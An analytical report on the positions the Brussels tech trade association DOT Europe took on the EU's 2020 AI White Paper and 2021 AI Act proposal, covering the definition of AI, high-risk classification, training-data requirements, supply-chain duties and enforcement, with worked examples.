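# DOT Europe's positions on the EU's 2020 AI White Paper and 2021 AI Act proposal

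## DOT Europe and the 2020 White Paper on AI

DOT Europe is a trade association in Brussels that represents large internet companies to European Union (EU) institutions. Its members have included Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, along with smaller firms such as Etsy and Yelp. It comments on proposed laws, including the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act began as a discussion document, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Commission, the EU's executive, followed it with a formal proposal in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments adopted an amended text in 2024.

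DOT Europe says it was founded in 2000 and relaunched under its present name in 2020. It was previously called EDiMA, short for European Digital Media Association. The name changed in the second half of 2020. The group still called itself EDiMA when it announced around mid-2020 that TikTok had joined, and it was using the new name by mid-December, when it commented on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

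DOT Europe is a small organisation. According to LobbyFacts' *european digital media association*, a page drawn from the EU's register of lobbyists, it had four full-time lobbyists and spent between €700,000 and €800,000 on lobbying in 2023. It works by consensus, so its papers contain what the whole membership could accept and are weak evidence of what individual members such as Google or Airbnb wanted.

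### The members and their stake in an AI law

On 19 February 2020, the day the White Paper came out, EDiMA listed 18 members: Airbnb, Allegro, Amazon, Apple, eBay, Etsy, Expedia, Facebook, Google, King, Mozilla, OLX, Snap, Spotify, TripAdvisor, Twitter, Verizon Media and Yelp. Most were American, but a few were European, such as Poland's Allegro and Sweden's Spotify. By 14 September 2021, when the association published its position on the AI Act, it had 21 members (DOT Europe, 2021). TripAdvisor had left, Verizon Media had returned to the name Yahoo, and four members were new: Microsoft, TikTok, the events platform Hopin and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

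Microsoft may not have been a newcomer. EDiMA wrote in February 2020 that its members "include" the 18, so the list may have been incomplete. AALEP's undated *BIGGEST TECH ASSOCIATIONS REPRESENTING DIGITAL COMPANIES* also names Microsoft as a member, and it probably predates Verizon's 2017 purchase of Yahoo because it lists "Yahoo! Europe" too. EDiMA itself was naming Microsoft as a member by mid-2020. The membership has kept changing since, and DOT Europe announced in June 2024 that Alibaba had joined.

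An AI law could affect these companies in several ways. Many of them make AI. The White Paper repeats an earlier definition of AI whose software examples include search engines, voice assistants and image analysis, products that Google, Apple and Amazon build. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply AI to other businesses through their cloud services, so a bank or a hospital may be running its own system on top of theirs. Members also use AI on their own sites. The European Commission noted that online intermediaries use AI to rank information and moderate content, and that how they do so can affect free expression, privacy and political freedoms. DOT Europe itself lists content moderation, along with transport and health, among the fields that AI will transform.

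### The White Paper's plan for high-risk AI

In a white paper, the European Commission sets out options and asks for comments before proposing any law. The first part of the White Paper on AI covered research, skills and funding, including a goal of more than €20 billion of AI investment a year across the EU. The second part covered regulation, starting with existing law. The Commission wrote that data protection, anti-discrimination, consumer and product safety law all applied to AI, but that the opacity of many systems made breaches hard to prove and that general product safety law did not cover services. Some member states had also begun their own schemes. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules for the most harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous, and Malta had a voluntary certificate. A company selling across the EU could therefore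 have to follow several sets of rules.

The Commission proposed a risk-based approach, which means setting legal duties by the risk of a use of AI, so that most uses carry few duties or none. Everything then depends on how the law picks out the risky uses. The White Paper's test had two conditions, and an application had to meet both to count as high-risk:

1. It operates in a sector where significant risks are likely. The Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples, and wanted the law to list the sectors exhaustively, with periodic revisions.
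2. Its use within that sector is itself likely to create significant risks. Regulators could judge this by the effect on people: legal or similarly significant effects on their rights, a risk of injury, death or serious damage, or effects that they cannot reasonably avoid.

A hospital appointment system, for example, would probably meet the first condition, because healthcare is likely to be on the list. It would fail the second, because a fault in the system does not normally put anyone in enough danger to justify regulation, so it would not be covered.

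As exceptions, some uses would be high-risk in any sector. These included AI in recruitment and in situations that affect workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance in public places by their faces or other bodily features) and other intrusive surveillance. The Commission added that it might consider "further specific applications affecting consumer rights", but did not name any.

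This test was fairly favourable to EDiMA's members. The Commission's examples of risky sectors did not include retail, travel booking, social media or music streaming. A social network's ranking of posts could have large effects on public debate and still fall outside the new requirements, because an application also had to meet the sector condition. Members were exposed mainly through the exceptions. The recruitment rule would have applied to any member that screened job applicants with AI, and the loosely worded remark about consumer rights could have been extended to much of what an online marketplace does. The cloud companies had a further concern because some of their customers work in healthcare and energy.

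Others found the test too crude. In its response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government agreed that the two conditions were clear and easy to understand but warned that their simplicity might cause problems with complex uses. Speech recognition may be one such use, because it belongs to no particular sector until a customer installs it in a clinic or a call centre. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission dropped the general two-part test and relied largely on a list of areas and uses in Annex III.

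The definition of AI mattered just as much, because the high-risk test would apply only to software that the definition covered. The European Commission wanted a definition flexible enough to keep up with the technology and precise enough for legal certainty, but left the drafting for later. It named "data" and "algorithms" as the main elements of AI, a description that fits almost any computer program. A footnote gave a longer definition from the Commission's advisory High-Level Expert Group. It said that AI systems perceive their environment, interpret data and decide on the best action towards a goal, and that they may "use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model". This definition could therefore include programs built on hand-written rules as well as those that learn from data.

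Developers of high-risk applications would have had to train them on data broad enough to cover the relevant dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination, for example by gender or ethnicity. They would also have had to keep records of how they chose the data and, in some cases, the data sets themselves. Deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, would have received information on its purpose, limits and expected accuracy. The system would have had to be robust, with reproducible results. Human oversight could take different forms. A person might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect, while a later review might be enough for a refused credit card application. For applications that were not high-risk, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label, with rules that would bind any company that chose to use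 it.

To enforce the requirements, the Commission wanted a prior conformity assessment, a check by the maker or an outside body that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. The EU already relies on such checks for many products. For AI, the check could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the training data. The Commission suggested that "notified bodies", outside assessors that member states designate, could carry out the assessments. Systems that keep learning might need repeated assessments, and a developer whose training data failed the check might have to retrain the system in the EU. National authorities would also monitor systems after their release.

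Two features of this plan were hard on internet companies. The rules would apply wherever a company was based, so the American members could not avoid them by developing their systems in the United States. The plan also relied on a kind of product law developed for goods that are finished when they leave the factory, while an online service may change every week. The White Paper left open how much change would require a new assessment.

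The Commission also had to decide who would carry each duty, since several companies are usually involved in developing and using an AI system. It proposed assigning each duty to the actor "best placed" to deal with the risk. A developer can best handle risks that arise while the system is being built, but may have little control over later risks, which the deployer should then address. Liability to people who suffer harm was a separate matter. The principle is sensible and hard to dispute, partly because it settles so little. If a cloud company sells a general tool and a client turns it into a system for sorting job applicants, the cloud company knows how the tool works and the client knows what it is for, so each is best placed to deal with some of the risk. EDiMA had members on both sides of that relationship.

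### EDiMA's reaction and the consultation

EDiMA responded to the White Paper within hours with a statement of a few sentences. Siada El Ramly, its director general, said she was "encouraged by this starting point" and promised to work with the Commission on "some of our shared concerns". The statement covered the whole digital package released that day, which also included a data strategy and a broader communication on Europe's digital future. It contains no position on the definition of AI, the high-risk test, prior assessment or the division of duties.

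The only concrete reference was to the association's own "Online Responsibility" paper, which EDiMA (2020) had published on 7 January. The paper, part of the run-up to the Digital Services Act, called for a new legal framework that would permit and encourage internet companies to do more against illegal content. Platforms do use AI to moderate content, but the proposal did not address which AI systems the EU should regulate.

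Platform rules took up much of the association's lobbying in these years. LobbyFacts lists 36 meetings between January 2015 and March 2024 with commissioners, members of their cabinets or directors-general. Copyright, disinformation and platform regulation recur in the subject lines, none of which mentions AI. One meeting in early February 2020, with a member of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's cabinet, had the "Digital package" on its agenda and may well have touched on the White Paper. The list excludes meetings with lower-ranking officials, so the association could have discussed AI with the Commission more often than the list shows.

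The Commission took comments on the White Paper until 14 June 2020, almost four weeks past its original deadline. Web searches found no reply from EDiMA, though the Commission's published contributions may include one, so any answers EDiMA gave on the definition, the high-risk test and the division of duties remain unknown. EDiMA's announcement about TikTok did list artificial intelligence among the issues on which the association represented the industry.

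The evidence on what business as a whole wanted is better. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed the answers to the Commission's questionnaire. Of the 1,216 contributions, it excluded 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the remaining 505, 201 came from companies and business associations, 52 of them in technology.

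The three political scientists gave each respondent two scores, both averages of six answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The first measures concern about AI: that it may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make compensation harder to obtain, or be inaccurate. The second, "regulatory stringency", measures how important the respondent thought mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Their statistical model gives these averages:

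| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business respondents were less worried than other respondents and wanted laxer rules, but they still strongly supported mandatory requirements, averaging 4.18 out of 5. Technology respondents scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, but the difference is only weakly significant. On stringency, they averaged 4.06 against 4.22 for other businesses, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of 168. Tallberg and colleagues also found that the gap between business and other respondents is wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

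These findings do not show what EDiMA wanted. The scores combine the answers of whole groups, and the only technology associations the study quotes are CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope, which are separate bodies with their own positions. Neither score covers the definition of AI, the two-part test or the split of duties between developer and deployer, which were the points on which an internet company had most to gain or lose.

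A high stringency score is also compatible with wanting a narrow law. The Commission meant the requirements to apply only to high-risk AI, so a company could rate human oversight "very important" and still hope that none of its products would count as high-risk. DOT Europe took a similar position in September 2021, when it supported the risk-based approach and asked the EU to limit the high-risk category to "dangerous and harmful applications".

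## The September 2021 paper on defining AI and high-risk uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, put forward on 21 April 2021, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, real-time biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would be legal if the system met detailed requirements and passed a conformity assessment. Some other uses would carry only a duty to inform people, for example that they were talking to a chatbot or that a realistic video was artificial. All remaining uses would carry no new duties, although the Commission wanted to encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

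DOT Europe responded to the proposal with a position paper in September 2021. Its online library dates the paper 8 September, but its press release of 14 September gives that day as the publication date, so the text was probably finished on the earlier date. The association addressed its requests to the Parliament and the Council, the co-legislators, which could still amend the proposal. The Council was collecting member states' comments on the articles until 26 October (Council of the EU, 2021).

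According to the library's summary, DOT Europe (2021) supported the aim of a single European framework that protects consumers and fundamental rights and also encourages investment. In the press release, DOT Europe also supported the risk-based approach, and Siada El Ramly, still its director general, warned that "vaguely defined categories" could undermine the law. Both texts state each demand in a phrase, without draft wording or much argument, so the case for the demands has to come largely from the proposal itself and from others who wanted similar changes.

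DOT Europe had good reason to support the general approach. In the memorandum accompanying the bill, the European Commission promised to impose burdens only on systems likely to pose high risks, with "very limited transparency obligations" for the rest. None of the listed high-risk uses covered web search, shopping recommendations, playlists or the ranking of social media posts, so most of what the association's members sold was in the lowest tier. It was in their interest to keep it there, which depended on how the law defined AI and high risk.

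### Which software counts as AI

Under Article 3(1) of the European Commission's text, software was an AI system if it met two conditions. It had to produce outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, in pursuit of objectives that people had set. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from Annex I of the proposal, which had three groups:

- machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, including deep learning
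- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply rules written by specialists
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods

The Commission could add similar techniques later without a new law.

The condition about outputs excluded very little. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales met both conditions, because it produces a prediction by a statistical method. The legal scholars Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021) concluded in *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* that the definition covered "almost every computer program". They expected uncertainty among developers and users, many of whom associate AI with machine learning rather than ordinary automation. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), another technology association, also called the definition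 too wide.

DOT Europe asked for the law to exclude "purely statistical or linear programming systems", which would have removed much of the third group.

An online retailer's delivery planner must send 100 parcels to a northern town and 80 to a southern one, drawing on 120 identical parcels at depot A and 60 at depot B. Sending a parcel from A costs €1 to the north and €3 to the south, while sending one from B costs €2 either way. Linear programming finds the cheapest plan when the total cost and all the limits are simple weighted sums, as they are here. The cheapest plan sends 100 parcels north and 20 south from A, and all 60 south from B, for a total of €280. Each parcel that A sent south instead of north would add €2.

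The planner learns nothing from data, and anyone can check its answer by hand. It would still have been an AI system, because it uses an optimisation method and recommends a plan. The label would have put almost no burden on the retailer, though a company could understandably find it silly. Delivery planning was not a high-risk use, and the planner does not talk to customers or generate images. The retailer would only have had to confirm these points.

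The same method would have been high-risk under the proposal if the retailer used it to assign rounds to individual drivers. The high-risk list included AI for "task allocation" in working relationships, and the Commission's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) extended this to people who work through online platforms. With DOT Europe's exclusion, the Act would not have applied even to a linear program that decides which courier gets the best-paid shift.

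**A loan scorer.** A lender uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant will default:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -2 + 3d - 0.2y + 0.7a$$

Here *d* is the applicant's debt as a share of annual income, *y* is the number of years in the current job, and *a* is 1 if the applicant lives in a district where past borrowers often defaulted and 0 otherwise. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%. An applicant from outside those districts who owes half a year's income and has been in the job for five years has an estimated risk of 18% and gets the loan. The same applicant in one of those districts would have an estimated risk of 31% and be refused. If those districts are home mainly to an ethnic minority, the formula disadvantages that minority even though it doesn't use ethnicity.

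Credit scoring was on the high-risk list, except where small firms built a system for their own use. The Commission included it because a score can determine access to housing, electricity and telephone services, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The provider would have had to manage risks, examine its data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. If the law excluded purely statistical systems, those duties could disappear even though the second applicant's score would still be 31%. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply, but the applicant might have to discover the problem after being refused, whereas the Act would have required the provider to look for it beforehand.

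It is also unclear whether DOT Europe's exclusion would have covered this program. Statisticians used logistic regression long before it became common in machine learning, and both fields now use it. One lender could fit the formula with a statistics package and another with a machine learning library, and both could get the same numbers. The proposal was meant to make the law less vague, but the word "purely" would itself have needed a definition.

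### The case for a narrower definition

Ebers and colleagues made a better argument for narrowing the definition of AI than any in DOT Europe's summaries. They wrote that the high-risk requirements respond to particular features of machine learning: opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. Simple logic-based programs have few or none of these features, so applying the same requirements to them may be overregulation.

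This works well for the delivery planner, but less well for the loan scorer. The loan formula is short and transparent, and it does not act on its own, but its weights come from data on past borrowers, which is the source of the discrimination. A lawmaker persuaded by Ebers and colleagues could keep such systems in the law and relax the requirements that make no sense for them. The Commission had already done a little of this by applying its quality criteria for training data only to systems that train models with data.

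The same scholars saw a reason to define AI broadly for the banned practices. It makes little difference to a citizen whether a public authority's social score comes from machine learning or from hand-written rules. DOT Europe's exclusion, as the press release worded it, applied to the whole definition and therefore also to the bans. An authority that ranked citizens by a plain statistical formula could have argued that it was not using AI.

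BusinessEurope (2021), a general business federation, suggested a different solution in *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*. It also found the definition too broad, and worried that administrative burdens would discourage investment and hurt competitiveness. It preferred the definition from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, with a focus on systems that "display intelligent behaviour" and act with some autonomy. This would separate programs by what they do instead of by the mathematics they use. A credit-scoring program that refuses loans automatically has some autonomy, while one that only gives a bank clerk a score arguably has none. However, a court would find the word "intelligent" hard to apply to either program. The final Act also replaced the list of techniques with a definition based on autonomy and inference.

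AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, rejected technique as a criterion. Its paper *Draft AI Act* argued that a system's impact on individuals and society should decide whether the law applies, and that "automated / algorithmic decision-making systems" would be a better term for what needed regulating. This test handles the loan scorer correctly, because the refused applicant suffers the same loss whatever the method. It also handles the delivery planner sensibly until the planner starts assigning work to people. AlgorithmWatch has the stronger position on these two examples. DOT Europe's complaint about absurdly broad coverage is fair, but it seems to be mostly about a label.

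The label did have some drawbacks. A company would have had to check each of its ordinary programs against the high-risk list. More importantly, the Commission could add uses to that list, so any program that counted as AI in 2021 could become high-risk later. A program outside the definition was better protected, because the Commission would first have had to add its technique to Annex I, and it could add only techniques similar to those already there. Companies that run thousands of statistical models had reason to want that protection.

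### Which uses count as high-risk

In place of the White Paper's two-part test, Article 6 of the proposal had two routes into the high-risk category. One was for AI in products that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, where the AI was either a safety component or the product itself. The other was for any system on the list in Annex III, which had eight areas:

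| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Identifying people at a distance, live or from recordings |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions, assessing students |
| Employment | Advertising vacancies, filtering applications, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks |
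| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scoring, dispatching emergency services |
| Law enforcement | Predicting offences, evaluating evidence |
| Migration and border control | Assessing risks from travellers, examining asylum claims |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges research and apply the law |

Many of these are government uses. The employment and credit uses were the most likely to affect internet companies. The reference to advertising vacancies could have covered a platform that uses AI to choose which users see a job advert. A marketplace that assesses customers for credit would have been treated the same as a bank.

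DOT Europe wanted to limit the high-risk category to "dangerous and harmful applications". Later, while campaigning for a narrow category, it said it expected a wider one to raise development costs and discourage innovation. The proposal partly supported this position in its recitals, according to which the category should be limited to systems with "a significant harmful impact" on health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission should weigh the severity and probability of the possible harm. But Article 6 contained no such test for the uses listed in Annex III, so any system on the list was high-risk, however minor its role. A program that only removes duplicate job applications arguably counts as "filtering applications" and would therefore have faced the same requirements as one that rejects candidates. The final Act exempts some minor tasks of this kind.

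The list was too blunt, but "harmful" is a poor replacement. A company has to know which rules apply before it assesses its system, and the assessment is partly meant to find out whether the system harms anyone. A hiring tool that marks down women may look just like a fair one until someone tests it. If providers could classify their own systems by harm, those who had looked least carefully for problems would find it easiest to conclude that there were none.

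The word "dangerous" is also a problem because it usually suggests physical injury. Refusing someone a loan can be harmful without being dangerous in that sense. If a use had to be both, credit scoring and recruitment might drop out of the category, leaving mainly medical devices, machinery and infrastructure. The phrase also fits poorly with the risk tiers, since the Commission meant to ban the practices it thought unacceptable and saw high-risk AI as useful technology that needs care. A bank can find credit scoring listed in Annex III, but it would have to judge for itself whether a use is "harmful".

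A list can identify candidate high-risk uses, and a test of harm can then exclude trivial cases. BusinessEurope took a similar position. It accepted that some uses in the listed areas needed special requirements, but asked for "objective and clear criteria" and for distinctions based on actual risk. It also wanted regulation only where someone had demonstrated a gap in existing law, which is a much harder condition to meet.

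AlgorithmWatch wanted every public or private organisation that deploys an automated decision-making system to carry out an impact assessment that would establish the risk level case by case. It feared that a fixed EU category could even reduce scrutiny if member states lost the right to impose additional requirements on such systems. Mandatory assessments would catch harmful uses that nobody had thought to list, but they would also apply to many harmless systems, which would remove much of what DOT Europe and BusinessEurope liked about the risk-based approach. A short form might be enough for delivery-planning software, but a large platform could have to complete thousands.

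### How the list could grow

In its summary, DOT Europe also asked for "modalities for amending the definition of high-risk AI", meaning a procedure for changing it. The proposal already had one in Article 7, which would have let the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use had to fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. To assess the risk, the Commission had to consider, among other things, how widely people used the system, whether it had already caused harm, whether those affected could opt out or were in a weak position, how easily the outcome could be reversed, and whether existing law offered redress.

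DOT Europe had a good case on procedure, although its summaries do not explain what was missing. One gap is that Article 7 let the Commission add uses but not remove them, so a use that proved harmless would have stayed on the list until the co-legislators amended the Act. Companies also had reason to want early warning, because a product could become high-risk years after its launch. Ebers and colleagues, who did not side with industry on the list's scope, asked for public consultation and for transparent risk assessments that would let companies anticipate additions.

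Unlike industry, the scholars wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas to the eight. They pointed to uses that the list had missed, including AI that sets insurance premiums and AI in housing. The Commission could probably have added insurance under Article 7 by treating it as an essential private service. Adding the ranking of social media posts would have been harder. Its wide use and its effect on many people at once would have counted towards listing it, but it has no obvious place among the eight areas. The nearest is "democratic processes", under which the Commission had listed only a tool for judges. The Commission could have tried to use that heading to regulate the ranking of political content, and DOT Europe's members would then have had to argue about what it meant.

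## The September 2021 paper on training data, supply-chain duties and enforcement

Beyond the classification rules, most of the proposal set out what companies had to do if their systems were high-risk. In its position paper, DOT Europe asked for changes to the training data requirements, the division of duties along the supply chain, and enforcement. The library summary and the press release list these requests with little explanation. In both, DOT Europe called the data requirements "impractical". In the press release, it also asked the co-legislators to clarify "the balance of responsibilities along the supply chain", and El Ramly warned that "complex enforcement mechanisms" could undermine the law. The more detailed reasons and all the worked examples below are independent analysis of the proposal, not DOT Europe's.

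About three weeks later, on 4 October, the *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act* (2021) set out a fuller industry case on all three subjects. DOT Europe was not among the ten signatories, so the letter is not evidence of DOT Europe's reasons for its positions.

### Training data "free of errors"

Article 10(3) of the proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Developers use training data to fit a model, validation data to adjust its settings and testing data to check the finished system on new examples. The rule covered only high-risk systems that learn from data, so it would not have applied to a music service's recommendations. A company that breached Article 10 could have been fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, the same maximum as for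 a banned practice.

Suppose a software firm has a million old job applications and pays people to label each one "suitable" or "unsuitable". They get 99% right, which leaves 10,000 wrong labels. The firm then hires new reviewers, who spend 30 seconds on each application. They correct 90% of the wrong labels, but they also make mistakes and spoil 0.1% of the right ones. If *e* is the number of wrong labels before a review, the number afterwards is:

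$$0.1e + 0.001(1{,}000{,}000 - e)$$

Each review takes about 8,300 hours of work, and the returns fall quickly:

| Review | Wrong labels left | Hours of work per wrong label removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,990 | 1 |
| Second | 1,197 | 11 |
| Third | 1,119 | 106 |

Further reviews would never bring the total below about 1,110, because at that point the reviewers introduce as many errors as they remove. The firm could not comply with the literal rule however much it spent. The example also depends on every application having a correct label, but two experienced recruiters may well disagree about the same candidate. The requirement that data be "complete" is no easier to satisfy. A form without the applicant's age is incomplete in one sense, but EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need.

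However, the European Commission intended the rule to help high-risk systems work safely and to keep them from becoming a source of unlawful discrimination. Suppose that 50,000 of the million applicants have foreign degrees and 25,000 of those are suitable, but the labellers wrongly reject 5,000 of the suitable ones. If they make no other mistakes, the data set has only half as many wrong labels as in the first example, but it is much more dangerous because a model trained on it will tend to mark down applicants with foreign degrees. Testing data with the same bias would hide the problem, since the model would agree with the wrong labels and appear accurate.

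The pattern of errors in a dataset can matter more than their number. Article 10(2) dealt with this more sensibly than Article 10(3), because it required developers to examine their data for possible biases, identify gaps and work out how to address them. Article 10(5) also let them process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

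A company facing a fine of 6% of turnover would be unwise to rely on regulators to tolerate imperfect data. A defender of the proposal could cite the recitals, which said data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose", but a recital cannot override the plain words of an article. Article 8(2) also told companies to take that purpose into account when complying, and the European Commission maintained that its requirements were already standard practice for many diligent operators.

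DOT Europe was right about the wording. Its remedy is less clear, because in the press release it proposed "modifying" the requirements and in the summary "avoiding" them. Removing them would have exempted the biased data set as well as the harmless one. A better solution was to move the recital's qualifications into the article, and the co-legislators eventually did something similar. The final text, reproduced in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025), requires data to be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible". Under that wording, a regulator could reasonably expect the software firm to pay for the first review, but hardly for the third.

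### Provider, user and everyone else

The proposal placed most duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. From Article 16 onwards, the provider of a high-risk system had to meet the requirements on data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It also had to run a quality management system, carry out the conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. After the sale, it had to monitor how the system performed, report serious incidents and correct any faults.

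Article 29 gave fewer duties to the user, meaning the organisation that operates the system, not the person it assesses. The user had to follow the provider's instructions, ensure that input data under its control were relevant, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs. If the user noticed a serious incident, it had to stop using the system and tell the provider.

Under Article 28, another company would take over the provider's duties if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose or substantially modified it. In the last two cases, the original provider would no longer count as the provider. A modification was substantial if it affected the system's compliance with the law.

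These rules work well when one company builds a product and another uses it. They are harder to apply when a cloud company sells a general text-analysis service, a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on it, and an employer uses the tool to shortlist applicants. Hiring was on the high-risk list, so the duties would have fallen as follows:

| Company | Position under the proposal | Main duties for the hiring tool | What it knows |
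|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Supplier of a general service that is not high-risk | Almost none | How it trained the language model, and the model's known weaknesses |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | The full list from Article 16 onwards | How the tool scores CVs, and the examples used to build it |
| Employer | User | Follow instructions, monitor the tool, keep logs | Its vacancies, its applicants and how its recruits turned out |

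The cloud company is not the provider of a high-risk system because the proposal classified systems by their intended purpose. It defined this purpose by what the provider said in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. If the cloud company's brochure recommended the service for ranking job applicants, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system.

The software firm has the most duties but lacks some of the information it needs. Suppose the tool gives lower scores to CVs that mention a career break because of a flaw in the language model. The firm can detect the lower scores without the cloud company's help by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the break. But it cannot show that the model's original training data were representative, because it has never had access to them. The proposal did not make clear whether Article 10 covered those data.

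Updates create another difficulty. If the cloud company replaces its language model, the software firm's tool may score people differently than it did when the firm tested it. The proposal required a new conformity assessment after any change that might affect compliance, but the firm might learn of the change only when a customer complained. The European Commission foresaw some of this and wrote in a recital that suppliers of pre-trained models, software and data "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users, but no article made this a duty.

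"Clarifying the balance" could therefore mean different things to the three companies. The cloud company would want the law to state that a customer's choice to screen CVs does not make the supplier responsible for the result, and to limit the technical information the supplier has to share. The software firm, by contrast, would want a right to documentation and advance notice of updates, which a small customer could rarely negotiate for itself.

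The employer could become the provider if it adapts the tool too far. Raising the score needed for an interview would probably not have this effect. Retraining the tool on the employer's own past hires could well be a substantial modification, and using it to choose whom to dismiss would change its purpose. As the provider, the employer would have to document and assess a system that someone else had built, and Article 28 gave it no right to the original provider's files.

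The cloud company cannot test its service for every use that its thousands of customers may find for it. But only the cloud company can repair the language model, and one repair would help every firm that builds on it. The cloud company should probably disclose what it knows about the general model, and the software firm should test the finished tool on CVs. The proposal required the testing but not the disclosure.

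The proposal also left a gap if an employer skipped the software firm and sent CVs straight to the general text service, with its own instructions for ranking them. Article 28's rule on changing a system's purpose covered only systems that were already high-risk, which the text service was not. The employer might have counted as a provider under the general definition, because it put a hiring system into service for itself, but this was arguable. If it was not a provider, nobody would have had to assess the system. DOT Europe's call for clarity is most persuasive here, though a clear answer would probably have meant more duties for someone.

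Portugal raised similar concerns in comments that the Council of the EU circulated as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It warned that the law might cover people who upload AI models to public repositories, or the operators of those repositories, even though they had not put a system on the market. It recommended excluding internal research and development.

DOT Europe's members could be in any of the three positions, since some sell cloud services, any of them could build a hiring tool for others, and all employ people. A general request to clarify the balance, like the one in the press release, suited an association that works by consensus because no member had to say which way the balance should move. DOT Europe (2023) later complained that negotiators were discussing these responsibilities without connecting them to liability, which suggests that it was partly concerned about who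 would pay for harm.

### Supervision in 27 countries

The proposal left enforcement mainly to the member states. Each would have to designate at least one competent authority, which could be an existing body, and name a national supervisory authority as its official point of contact. Market surveillance authorities would investigate systems already on sale. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights could demand a company's documentation and ask for technical tests. At EU level, a European Artificial Intelligence Board of national and Commission representatives would give advice and encourage authorities to apply the law consistently.

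DOT Europe objected that this enforcement system was too complex and called for "streamlining". A large company might agree. The maker of the CV-screening tool would carry out one conformity assessment and could then sell the tool across the EU, but authorities in 27 countries could each ask for its files, in different languages, and reach different conclusions about whether the tool treated women fairly. The division could be awkward even within one country. If a bank used the tool to hire staff, the financial supervisor would be responsible, while another authority would deal with the same tool at a supermarket.

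A single supervisor would spare the company much of this. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base already takes the lead in cross-border cases. For several of DOT Europe's American members, that country is Ireland, and critics have long complained that its regulator acts too slowly. DOT Europe may have wanted a similar arrangement for AI, but "streamlining" could equally mean one authority per country or a stronger European board.

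The proposal already partly addressed the problem of conflicting decisions. An authority that restricted a system would have to inform the other member states and the Commission. If none of them objected within three months, the measure would count as justified; otherwise, the Commission would decide. This procedure would eventually have settled a dispute over the CV-screening tool, but it would not have reduced the number of authorities that could open an inquiry.

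AlgorithmWatch agreed that the roles of the enforcement bodies needed clarifying, but it worried mainly about weak supervision. It wanted authorities to be independent, well funded and expert in both technology and fundamental rights. It had good reason to worry, because the European Commission expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff, depending on its existing structures, or between 27 and 675 across the EU.

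These few officials mattered a great deal because the proposal let most providers of systems on the high-risk list, including hiring tools, do their own conformity assessments. Only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor. In the 2020 consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, "especially from the business associations", preferred self-assessment combined with later checks by authorities. Industry had obtained the self-assessment that businesses largely favoured, so it had a weak case for lighter checks afterwards. Merging overlapping authorities would be reasonable if the merged body had enough inspectors.

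AlgorithmWatch also wanted more third-party oversight of the assessments, and affordable ways for people to contest automated decisions. The proposal gave rejected job applicants no right to complain to the new authorities, so they would have had to rely on other laws or hope that an inspector chose to examine the hiring tool. A single supervisor in another country could make this worse unless applicants could still complain at home, in their own language.

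## How the demands fared from 2022 to 2026

DOT Europe kept making its 2021 case while Parliament and the Council worked on their amendments. In November 2022, DOT Europe (2022) launched an online video campaign with real-life examples of useful AI, such as programs that do tedious work quickly or analyse large collections of images and text. Many of these programs only make suggestions, for instance to people working in diagnosis or nature conservation. The association argued that it would be disproportionate to classify such programs as high-risk, or to cover them in the Act at all, as some legislators wanted.

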